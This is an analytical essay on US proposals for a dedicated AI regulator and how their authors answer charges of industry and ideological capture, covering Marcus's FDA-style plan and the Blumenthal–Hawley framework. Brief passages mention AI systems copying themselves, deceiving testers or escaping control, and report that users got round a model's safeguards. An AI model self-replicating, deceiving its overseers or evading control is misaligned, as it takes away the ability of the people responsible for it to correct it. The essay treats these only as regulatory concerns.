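# Proposals for a Dedicated US AI Agency and How Their Authors Answer the Charge of Capture

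## What an AI agency would do and what it means for one to be captured

A dedicated AI agency is a government body whose only or main task is to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). The United States does not have one. Each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field: the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices that contain AI, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines hiring software, and the Department of Transportation oversees self-driving cars. Since 2023, some people worried about the risks of AI have proposed that Congress create one agency for the whole technology. Critics reply that such an agency would end up serving the companies it regulates or the safety movement that asked for it.

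Three proposals show how advocates of an AI agency answer the charge of capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called in 2023 for a national AI agency modelled on the FDA. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced AI Act, a complete bill offered to legislators as model legislation. It would require permits for advanced systems and limit who may serve in the agency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, soon attacked the bill for the reach of the agency's powers.

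### One agency or many, and with what powers

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue against a single AI regulator. They count at least eight agencies that already regulate AI products. A new agency would have to absorb their powers or coordinate with them, and it would lack their knowledge of employment, finance or medicine. It might also draw scarce technical staff away from them. The FDA approved its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, and a new agency would start without that experience.

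Some of what Guha and colleagues describe supports the case for a dedicated agency. No existing agency has jurisdiction over all AI systems, and if registers and incident reports sit in separate offices, nobody can easily see a pattern across them. A regulator can crash-test a car because it knows roughly how people drive, but developers train general-purpose models with no single application in mind. Guha and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt that anyone can write good standards for licensing such models. It also means that no sector regulator is clearly responsible for a model until someone puts it to a particular use, and a dedicated agency would fill that gap.

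The proposals draw on five powers. The definitions of registration, licensing and audits follow Guha and colleagues.

- Registration: developers give the government information about a model, and the law may forbid the use of unregistered ones. Officials review little.
- Licensing: a developer must meet set criteria before training or releasing certain models. Officials review the application and can later revoke the licence.
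- Audits: auditors verify that a system meets the rules. They may work for the developer, for an outside firm or for the government.
- Recall: the agency orders a developer to withdraw a model already in use.
- Rule-making: the agency writes the binding detail that Congress leaves open, such as which models count as advanced and which tests they must pass.

Licensing and rule-making carry most of the risk of capture. Licensing determines who may compete, and a small change to a threshold in a rule can exempt a company from the law.

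### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve a particular group at the expense of the public interest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through identifiable channels. By this test, it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a rule that benefits the public, or when officials write a bad rule without any company's help.

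The public interest is the awkward part of the test. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 distinct goals. Anyone who alleges capture therefore also takes a position on what the public ought to want. Guha and colleagues describe a precedent in financial auditing, where some critics complain that the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies overreaches, and others that it defers to accounting firms.

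Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank experts. Four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table below gives the six channels experts named most often, with the remedies Wei and colleagues list.

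| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 | Earlier access for groups outside industry; reporting and monitoring rules |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 | Disclosure rules; stronger civil society groups |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing | 10 | Independent funding; academic access to computing and data |
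| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 | Reporting and monitoring rules that let officials check company information |
| Status: officials' deference to admired executives and engineers | 7 | None specific; further research |
| Media capture: influence over journalists and outlets | 7 | Disclosure rules; stronger civil society groups |

They add some general safeguards: technical staff inside government, watchdogs, independent review of rules, and advisory boards or public advocates.

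The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, was not among the top six channels. A common safeguard against it is the cooling-off period, a fixed time during which someone may not move from a company to its regulator, or lobby the regulator after leaving it, but this does little about agenda-setting. Still, several experts expected more movement between government and industry once rules exist. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s and saw few credible experts who had no ties to industry and would not seek a job there after government. To limit the revolving door's influence, Wei and colleagues recommend stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, ethics offices that understand AI, and better pay for regulators.

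Most of the experts did not think that US policy was already captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that this was happening or would work. Nobody suggested that companies were seeking capture by shaping the structure of government bodies, but in early 2024 there was no AI agency whose structure was worth trying to influence. The sample was small and not random, so the counts show which concerns were most common among these insiders, not how strong each channel of capture is.

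In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. They found 249 instances. The most frequent were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and evasion or strained readings of existing law. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

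The results depend heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Two people coded each article, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common before discussing their differences. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. By Wei and colleagues' test, they have catalogued influence without establishing its outcome. Still, the influence that interviewees feared in one study and journalists recorded in the other was mostly companies resisting rules, and much less often companies asking for strict ones.

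### The charge of industry capture

Industry capture is capture by the regulated companies. The older theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, predicts that established firms will welcome strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies a later version, Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, to AI. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans closed their legal competitors.

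In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists. They make the moral case for regulation, which large developers support for their own reasons. The resulting compliance costs burden small firms most, so large ones gain market share. This requires no conspiracy, and the R Street Institute grants that many advocates are sincere. It also argues that fierce competition gives developers a motive to support regulation, noting that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen about 80 per cent since 2023. Lawmakers who do not understand the models must rely on the industry's experts, who can then help define legal categories so that the costs fall on others.

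Guha and colleagues consider licensing particularly prone to capture. They draw their evidence from medicine, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and research links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licences in health care. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a licensing agency for AI before the Senate in May 2023, a writer in the libertarian magazine Reason called the result "cozy crony capitalism".

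It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. One economist told Wei and colleagues that it makes no sense to talk about regulatory barriers to entry when training runs cost a billion dollars, because the price of computing already keeps small firms out. A licence requirement could still hurt mid-sized rivals or open-source projects, especially if the threshold for needing a licence is set below the frontier.

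The point about expertise is harder to answer. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) write that regulators lack the skill to turn legal goals into technical requirements, but that if they rely on industry for the standards, private companies make choices that belong to democratically accountable officials. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to take the developer's word. The R Street Institute would avoid the problem by leaving more of the work to private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters. But companies can capture those bodies too, and Wei and colleagues list private auditors and standards bodies among the targets.

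### The charge of ideological capture

Ideological capture is capture by people who share a contested view, here usually the view that advanced AI threatens catastrophe. Wei and colleagues' definition excludes it because they study only corporate influence, though they note that other special interests can also sway policy. The first half of their test still applies, so one has to show an outcome against the public interest and trace it to the group.

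The strongest version of the charge is that an agency created to prevent catastrophe would judge every new model by one theory of danger, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Such an agency needs people who have studied catastrophe, and many of them come from a small circle of organisations with the same funders. These people would help write the agency's mandate, fill its posts, choose its tests and judge the results. According to the charge, the agency would then neglect other harms, such as discrimination or the loss of useful products that never appear.

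Critics can point to some evidence from Congress. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation for Politico, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Bordelon, the network was pushing policymakers to treat an AI apocalypse as their top concern, which could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Miguel (2023), writing in the right-wing magazine The New American, added that one fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

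Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Horizon argues that lawmakers failed to keep up with social media and the gig economy and need people who understand the next technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The safety movement is not the only source of outside money. Wei and colleagues cite reporting that Google and Microsoft also funded congressional staff, and one of their experts said that some government roles have no public funding.

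Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Stretton described the fellows as the AI industry's people, while Bordelon described them as promoting a doctrine that might also help the industry. To establish capture, a critic would also have to show what a fellow changed in a law or a decision, and that the change left the public worse off.

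The two charges came together again in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws that hurt start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and the co-author of *Regulatory Markets*. Clark called the attack perplexing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported SB 53, a California law that exempts firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but it does not settle whether a company that warns of danger gains influence over how lawmakers define that danger.

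### Four questions for each proposal

Strict limits on hiring from AI companies close the revolving door, but they also shrink the pool of qualified people and may tilt it towards the safety movement. A proposal that guards against industry capture can therefore make ideological capture more likely.

An AI agency can get expertise by employing its own testers, paying outside auditors or relying on what developers submit. Its funding and access to models determine which of these is realistic, regardless of what the statute requires.

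An AI agency would need rules on who can challenge its decisions. If only the applicant can appeal, the agency will hear that it was too strict but never that it was too lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets members of the public comment on reactor licences and take part in hearings. But if rights to sue are broad, companies can use litigation to stall enforcement.

If Congress, the president or a court can overrule the agency, they might protect the public from a captured regulator. But a well-connected company can also turn to them when the regulator says no.

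## Gary Marcus: a national AI agency modelled on the drug regulator

Marcus first proposed an international agency. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist in April 2023, he and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford, warned about cybercrime, election misinformation and newly designed toxins. In a passage Marcus quoted in a newsletter that autumn, they called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with guidance and support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academia and "society at large". The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, replied that governments and large technology companies already hold great power, and asked who would decide who represents society at large. Marcus's later plans for a national agency leave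 much the same question unanswered.

Marcus took the idea to the Senate on 16 May 2023, before a Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin asked which existing agency could address the dangers the witnesses had described. Marcus answered that many agencies could respond in some ways, but that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript for the website Tech Policy Press. He said the risks were too many, and the technology moved too fast, for officials with other work. He also still wanted an international agency.

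### Review before release, recall afterwards

Marcus (2023) gave the fullest account of the design in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to senators' questions four weeks after the hearing. He asked for a national agency agile enough to scan new technology for risks and opportunities, coordinate the existing agencies and find gaps in the law. He also wanted a review like the FDA's for any AI system that a company plans to release widely. The company would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe. Outside experts would examine it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. After a wide release, auditors would look for bias, medical misinformation and other harms. At the hearing, Marcus had also said that the agency should have the authority to recall products.

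Marcus would base the full review on how many people a system reaches. He told the senators that he worried about companies releasing systems to around 100 million people without any external review, and that a release to one million or ten million might be acceptable. Altman preferred a threshold based on the computing that goes into a model or, better, on what the model can do. Marcus's threshold spares researchers and small firms, which partly answers the complaint that licensing protects large companies. But a dangerous system with few users might get only a light check.

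Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model write code and act on the internet with little supervision. A company that wanted to offer something similar to the public would register a small research trial. Before a wide release, it would have to argue that criminals could not use the program for break-ins or fraud, or that its safeguards would limit the damage. The outside experts might ask for the results of simulated attacks, or insist that the program run without access to the user's files. If they were satisfied that the benefits outweighed the harms, the company would get its licence. Auditors would keep checking the product, and the agency could recall it if attacks followed.

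The real Auto-GPT does not fit these steps well. Outside developers built it as open-source software, a few weeks after OpenAI released plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other services. No company was planning a launch to 100 million people, and no agency can recall copies that users have already downloaded. An agency could restrict the OpenAI model the program relied on, but then OpenAI would need a safety case covering whatever other developers might build with it. Marcus said an external agency should demand reassurance before such a release, but he did not say who should provide it.

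### What the hearing settled about capture

Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and offered to recommend other people. His company would be one of the first to need a licence, so he was offering to suggest who should regulate it.

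Altman's support for an agency fed the suspicion that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. He told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that a burden OpenAI could carry might crush a smaller company. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked IBM's Montgomery whether the United States should have an agency to regulate the technology, she said "I don't think so". She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce without delay. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency that monitored AI, she said "Oh, absolutely." The two large companies at the hearing wanted different things, which counts against the view that established firms naturally favour licensing.

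The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains two exchanges that bear directly on capture. Senator Peter Welch asked what perils a new agency would bring, and Marcus named regulatory capture. The government might appear to act, he said, while nothing really changed except that the burden of compliance kept small companies out. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, then warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

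Hawley went further, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the pattern for a hundred years. Instead of an agency, he proposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue a company themselves. Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but work too slowly, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would really be slower than Congress, and argued that companies would change their behaviour for fear of a huge claim. Marcus said he did not want to rule out litigation, but that existing law had gaps and it was unclear how a court would deal with a foreign actor who produced billions of pieces of misinformation.

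Marcus had good reasons to want more than lawsuits, but he did not answer the premise of Hawley's question, which was that the companies would come to control the agency. That September, Hawley himself proposed licences as well as lawsuits, in a framework he published with Blumenthal.

### Independent scientists as the safeguard

Marcus would counter industry capture by involving people who do not work for the industry. He told the Senate that independent scientists should have access to systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, so that they and the government could hold the companies' "feet to the fire". He also wanted far more transparency about training data and how models work. He said the public need not see everything, but some enforcement body should be able to inspect the data and run its own tests.

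A week after the hearing, Marcus gave a talk at the International Monetary Fund. His slides, titled *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, included the words "Beware the nightmare: regulatory capture". In his bleak scenario for the 2020s, a few companies become more powerful than states and shut out competition with rules they devise themselves.

In *Controlling AI*, a newsletter article reprinted by Communications of the ACM, Marcus (2023) was alarmed that accounts of Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with technology executives scarcely mentioned scientists. He argued that if large companies wrote the rules without outside input, the rules would probably be wrong, and he asked that scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society be included. He had sat three feet from Altman and thought him at least partly sincere. But he thought Altman's sincerity hardly mattered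 because, as he understood it, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead whatever Altman wanted.

Marcus's proposal deals well with some channels of influence. Outside reviewers with access to a model need not take the developer's word for its safety, and giving people outside industry a say makes it harder for companies to set the agenda. The proposal does much less about influence on the agency's own staff. In his written replies, Marcus included no rules on conflicts of interest, appointments or cooling-off periods. He acknowledged, "I am not an expert in the exact structure of regulatory agencies", and offered the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or risks.

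The agency remained the central proposal in his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. Hendrix (2024) interviewed him about the book in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*. It makes roughly eleven policy demands, including data privacy, liability and independent oversight, and in it Marcus calls an enduring, empowered and nimble agency "the single best thing that Congress could do". He argued that nobody expects senators to study the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and that they are no better placed to judge each new AI model. He praised the Federal Trade Commission's work under existing law, but described the general approach as "muddling through". He did not expect Congress to create the agency soon, because it would encroach on the responsibilities of so many others. In the meantime, he wanted the public to boycott generative AI tools whose makers do not pay artists and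 writers.

### What the drug-regulator model needs

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, studied what it would take to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs. The FDA is powerful because a company cannot market a drug without its approval. It can also ban people who break the law from the industry. AI has no equivalent approval point, and it is hard to say where one should be. If the market includes every company that builds AI for internal use, it includes Walmart. Other firms buy a model and adjust it, and the law would have to specify whether they or the original developer must apply for approval. Marcus would require approval before wide release, so a model that a company uses only in its own business would not need it.

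Copying the FDA would also mean copying its weaknesses, including its dependence on fees from the companies it reviews. By one 2022 estimate, these fees pay for 65 per cent of its work. The FDA negotiates with the industry over how it will use the money, then reports to the companies on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now thinks this gives the industry leverage over its regulator. In his replies, Marcus wanted AI companies to pay for inspections that check their training data for copyrighted work. That is reasonable for an audit, but an agency that depended on such payments would be in the same position as the FDA.

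An agency modelled on the FDA would also inherit its revolving door. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. A cooling-off period could have delayed the move, but Marcus doesn't propose one. The agency would also face a problem that drug regulators don't, because testing large models takes computing power. The agency or its outside experts would probably rent that power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all sell AI products that the agency would have to review.

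Marcus asks for agility more often than any other quality, but it has become harder to achieve since he testified. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Marcus wants an agency because Congress cannot write a new law for each model, so the agency's officials would constantly have to apply a general law to new products. A company that disliked the result could ask a court to interpret the law differently. AI Now advises Congress to give any new agency explicit power to interpret its statute, though even that may not survive every challenge.

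### Who would choose the scientists?

Marcus never says who would select the outside experts or how anyone would check that they were independent. Many academics depend on AI companies for money and computing, and their scientific views could also bias them. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks alone will not produce reliable AI, and he wants the government to fund other approaches. A panel that shared his view might reject every safety case for a language model, while researchers who had built their careers on such models might accept one too easily. A rule on appointments could require a mix of views, or at least make the selection of experts public.

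Marcus's views expose him to the charge of ideological capture more than the design of his agency does. He is a poor fit for what David Sacks has called the "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Marcus did sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, though he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". That autumn he complained that a British AI summit was concentrating on long-term risk, and asked for a balanced portfolio that included present harms. By 2024 he was telling Hendrix that company leaders use doomsday talk to distract from problems they do not know how to fix.

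A broad mandate makes it less likely that one theory of catastrophe will take over the agency, but other contested views could still influence it, and those about misinformation are the most likely to cause trouble. Marcus and Reuel had suggested that their international agency might consider how to penalise the spread of misinformation on a wide scale. The Reason Foundation objected that experts would then decide what is true, and that any government wishing to control speech could cite them. A similar objection applies to the national agency, because Marcus wants its audits to cover misinformation. Auditing a chatbot's answers on immigration would offend many more people than measuring how often it gets drug doses wrong. Marcus did foresee a quarrel over priorities. One of his slides for the IMF imagines that people in "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" cannot agree on anything and that Congress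 gives up in disgust. But he did not consider what would happen if one side won and staffed the agency.

### The White House version in 2026

In May 2026 the White House came close to adopting a version of the idea. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reported that President Trump postponed signing an executive order on the afternoon planned for the ceremony. Trump signed an order on 2 June. Marcus welcomed it that day, in *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, as very much along the lines of the "preflight checks" he had recommended to Kennedy three years before. The order was much weaker than those checks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed to a clause under which nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

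Within two weeks Marcus was more critical. In *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he objected that companies could ignore the tests, which dealt mainly with cybersecurity. He was angrier about a separate Commerce Department export-control order, which had led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. By his account, officials panicked when Amazon showed them that users could get round Fable's safeguards, although users can do the same with essentially every language model. He thought Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself by exaggerating the risk of catastrophe and calling for export controls. If his account is right, the government acted against one large technology company's product on evidence from another, and independent reviewers could have told it how common the flaw was.

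The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, drew the opposite lesson in July. It observed that nobody knew what had made the models under review too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It concluded that the order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, and that giving any agency such power would probably lead to capture and political interference. Marcus still wants the government to examine models before mass release, under oversight that is bipartisan, technically well informed and proactive. Congress could require bipartisanship by law, for instance by limiting how many seats on a commission one party may hold. But the only structure Marcus has suggested is a single commissioner, as at the FDA, and that structure offers no such protection.

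## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework: licences from an independent oversight body

Unlike Marcus, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed rules on conflicts of interest, though only in a single sentence. Their framework, which Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, outlines a future law in five short parts: licensing, legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. It combines the agency that Blumenthal wanted with the lawsuits that Hawley had preferred in May.

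### What a company would need for a licence

Companies would need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators set no threshold for "sophisticated" and do not define "high-risk". Because a facial recognition model can be small and cheap, the requirement could cover firms far smaller than OpenAI.

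An applicant would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences. But the senators did not require the body to find that a model was safe, so on a literal reading, a developer qualifies by having a testing programme, whatever the results.

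At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 25 July 2023, Blumenthal noted that Anthropic had spent months with biosecurity experts checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, while another company, he understood, had used graduate students. The oversight body would have to decide whether the graduate students' testing was good enough, and a company with friends there would have an advantage. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that the level of expertise must be very high, but thought fixed requirements mattered less than a process that could change when a trusted test turned out to be wrong. Such a process is sensible engineering, but it would also give officials more discretion.

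The transparency rules would help outsiders notice a lax regulator. The body would run a public database of models and serious incidents, and developers would have to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate a model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the July hearing that researchers cannot rely on companies' goodwill. He had spent three years negotiating access to data with a large platform, which pulled out at the end. He learned from an official at the OECD, an international economic organisation, that he was about the tenth person to report this experience.

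The framework addresses capture directly in one sentence of its licensing section. To limit capture and the revolving door, it calls for "strong conflict of interest rules" for the body's staff. The senators did not specify a cooling-off period or a ban on owning shares in AI companies, or say whether the rules would cover outside advisers.

### Lawsuits and state attorneys general

Two other parts of the framework could limit the damage if companies captured the body. One would give people a private right of action when an AI system harms them, for instance by breaching their privacy or violating their civil rights. The other is only a suggestion that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the federal body.

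In July, Blumenthal defended the private right of action by saying that in many instances "agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate" and that private lawsuits are a very good check. Hawley argued that rights on paper mean nothing to people who can't get into court. The two had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms.

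Neither senator made the same argument for state attorneys general at the July hearing or at the next one, on 12 September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing shows Blumenthal speaking of the "deep and abiding affection" that he and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, had for the office's enforcement powers, but he did not connect those powers to capture. The argument would still have worked, because most state attorneys general are elected and a company that had won over one federal regulator would have to worry about dozens of them.

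Both checks work better against a regulator that is too lenient than against one that shuts out competitors. A right to sue over harmful AI products doesn't help a start-up get a licence it has been refused. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic.

A licence could also weaken the lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a clause in federal law blocked many of the state-law claims that injured patients could otherwise bring over FDA-approved medical devices. If Congress wrote a similar clause for AI, a licence from a captured body could protect a company from both the regulator and the courts. Nothing in the framework prevents this, so a bill based on it would need to state that a licence is no defence to a lawsuit.

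### What the witnesses wanted

Russell argued that AI will need an overall regulator if it comes to produce most of the country's economic output. He also doubted that any government agency could match the developers' resources. By the figures he had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into companies working on artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in all areas.

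His answer was compulsory recall. If a system did something on a list of forbidden acts, such as copying itself or helping terrorists build biological weapons, the company would have to withdraw it until the company could show that the violation would never happen again. The agency would only need to establish that the system had broken a rule, not understand the system better than its developer did. This makes the regulator less dependent on company expertise, but it means waiting for a violation. Blumenthal, who had dealt with recalls as an attorney general, remembered that many consumers ignored them.

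Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, supported an agency because Congress could not foresee every rule that would be needed in two or three years. Amodei did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, so long as it acted fast, but he warned that without good ways to measure the risks, the whole apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". Even an agency free of corruption can approve whatever companies send it if it has no test that a dangerous model would fail.

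In September Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed the framework. He wanted an independent agency to oversee licences for advanced models and high-risk uses. He would still have left drugs to the FDA, and he expected every other agency to learn to assess AI in its own field. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what would need a licence, Smith said it should mostly be the deployment of a model. He compared this to Boeing, which cannot sell a new aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it.

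The comparison is less reassuring than Smith intended. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee found that the aviation regulator had delegated too much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Blumenthal brought up the 737 MAX at the same hearing, but only to show that other countries had looked to the United States to approve the redesign. A body that licensed AI developers on the strength of their own testing programmes could also come to rely too heavily on the companies it regulates.

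William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, where many laws already applied, but thought the government could effectively regulate only how models were used. He said that most models fit on a large USB drive and that people who could not create them in the United States would do so elsewhere. He dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction.

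Each company's position suited its business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, so it gains from having many developers. Microsoft could afford a licence, and Smith also wanted security requirements for data centres, which Microsoft runs. He acknowledged the danger to competition, saying that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it, but neither he nor the senators specified how hard would be too hard.

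In September, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, came closest to discussing capture. He argued that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-ticking exercises that leave their business models intact. He called such procedures necessary but insufficient, and wanted outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. The framework's licence conditions are largely procedures of this kind. A ban leaves officials with fewer decisions that a company could influence.

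### Does one sentence answer the critics?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that well-connected firms would capture a licensing system. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, objected that licensing would harm innovation.

Strong conflict-of-interest rules would answer part of the first objection. They could stop an official from licensing a former employer, or from leaving to work for a company whose application he or she had just approved. But a well-connected firm can gain influence in other ways. Smith helped shape the senators' thinking through public testimony, which no staff rule would or should have stopped. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named agenda-setting and lobbying as the main channels of influence, and the framework's sentence on conflicts addresses neither. The right to sue and the public database do more to answer the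 Foundation's objection than the conflicts sentence, which the senators wrote to deal with capture.

The sentence does not answer the second objection. Honest officials can be slow, and strict rules may make them slower by excluding people who know the technology. Blumenthal insisted that avoiding harm to innovation had to be an objective. That would have required deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal and a clear exemption for small developers, but the framework contains none of these.

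The framework also leaves most of the body's structure undecided. It refers at one point to a "new" oversight body but doesn't specify whether this would stand alone or sit inside a department. In July Blumenthal thought the body's name mattered less than its enforcement power and resources. The framework has no rules on who would appoint the leaders, how long they would serve or who would pay for the work.

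The framework also has no guard against ideological capture. Conflict-of-interest rules usually cover money and jobs, not convictions, and it is unclear whether they would apply to an official who had held a fellowship funded by a foundation worried about AI catastrophe. The choice of witnesses in July gives the charge some support, since Amodei, Bengio and Russell all warned of catastrophic risks and no sceptic testified with them. September's panel was more mixed. The oversight body's broad mandate, which includes deepfakes, children's safety and jobs, would offer some protection, as it would for Marcus's agency.

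### From an independent body to a federal department

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Two years later, on 29 September 2025, he and Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate, with a quite different design. The independent body was gone. The Department of Energy would test any system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (The floating-point operation, or FLOP, is the usual unit for counting the computing that goes into training.)

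Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the department could not block a system's release because it did badly in the tests. It would report the results and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The options would include licensing and a new agency.

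This leaves less to capture, because the department would not choose who may compete. The senators also guarded against a regulator quietly exempting a company by moving a threshold. The department could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

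In other respects the bill is weaker than the framework. It has no conflict-of-interest rule, no role for state attorneys general and no private right of action. The testing would be classified, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the department had been lenient with anyone. The bill provides for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

The bill also puts more emphasis on catastrophe. The department would have to assess the chance of "artificial superintelligence" and propose ways to manage it, possibly including nationalisation. The bill still covers civil liberties and labour markets, but its tests concentrate on loss of control, deception and weapons. If Congress openly chooses this emphasis, that is not capture, though it would still affect whom the department hired and what its staff looked for. The bill had not moved since its referral to committee, according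 to Legisletter's June 2026 bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*.

Three later proposals would put a regulator in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

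| Proposal | Who oversees | Power over release | Checks outside the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (2023) | Independent body | Licence | Private lawsuits; perhaps state attorneys general |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | No release without taking part in testing | Congress must approve a new threshold |
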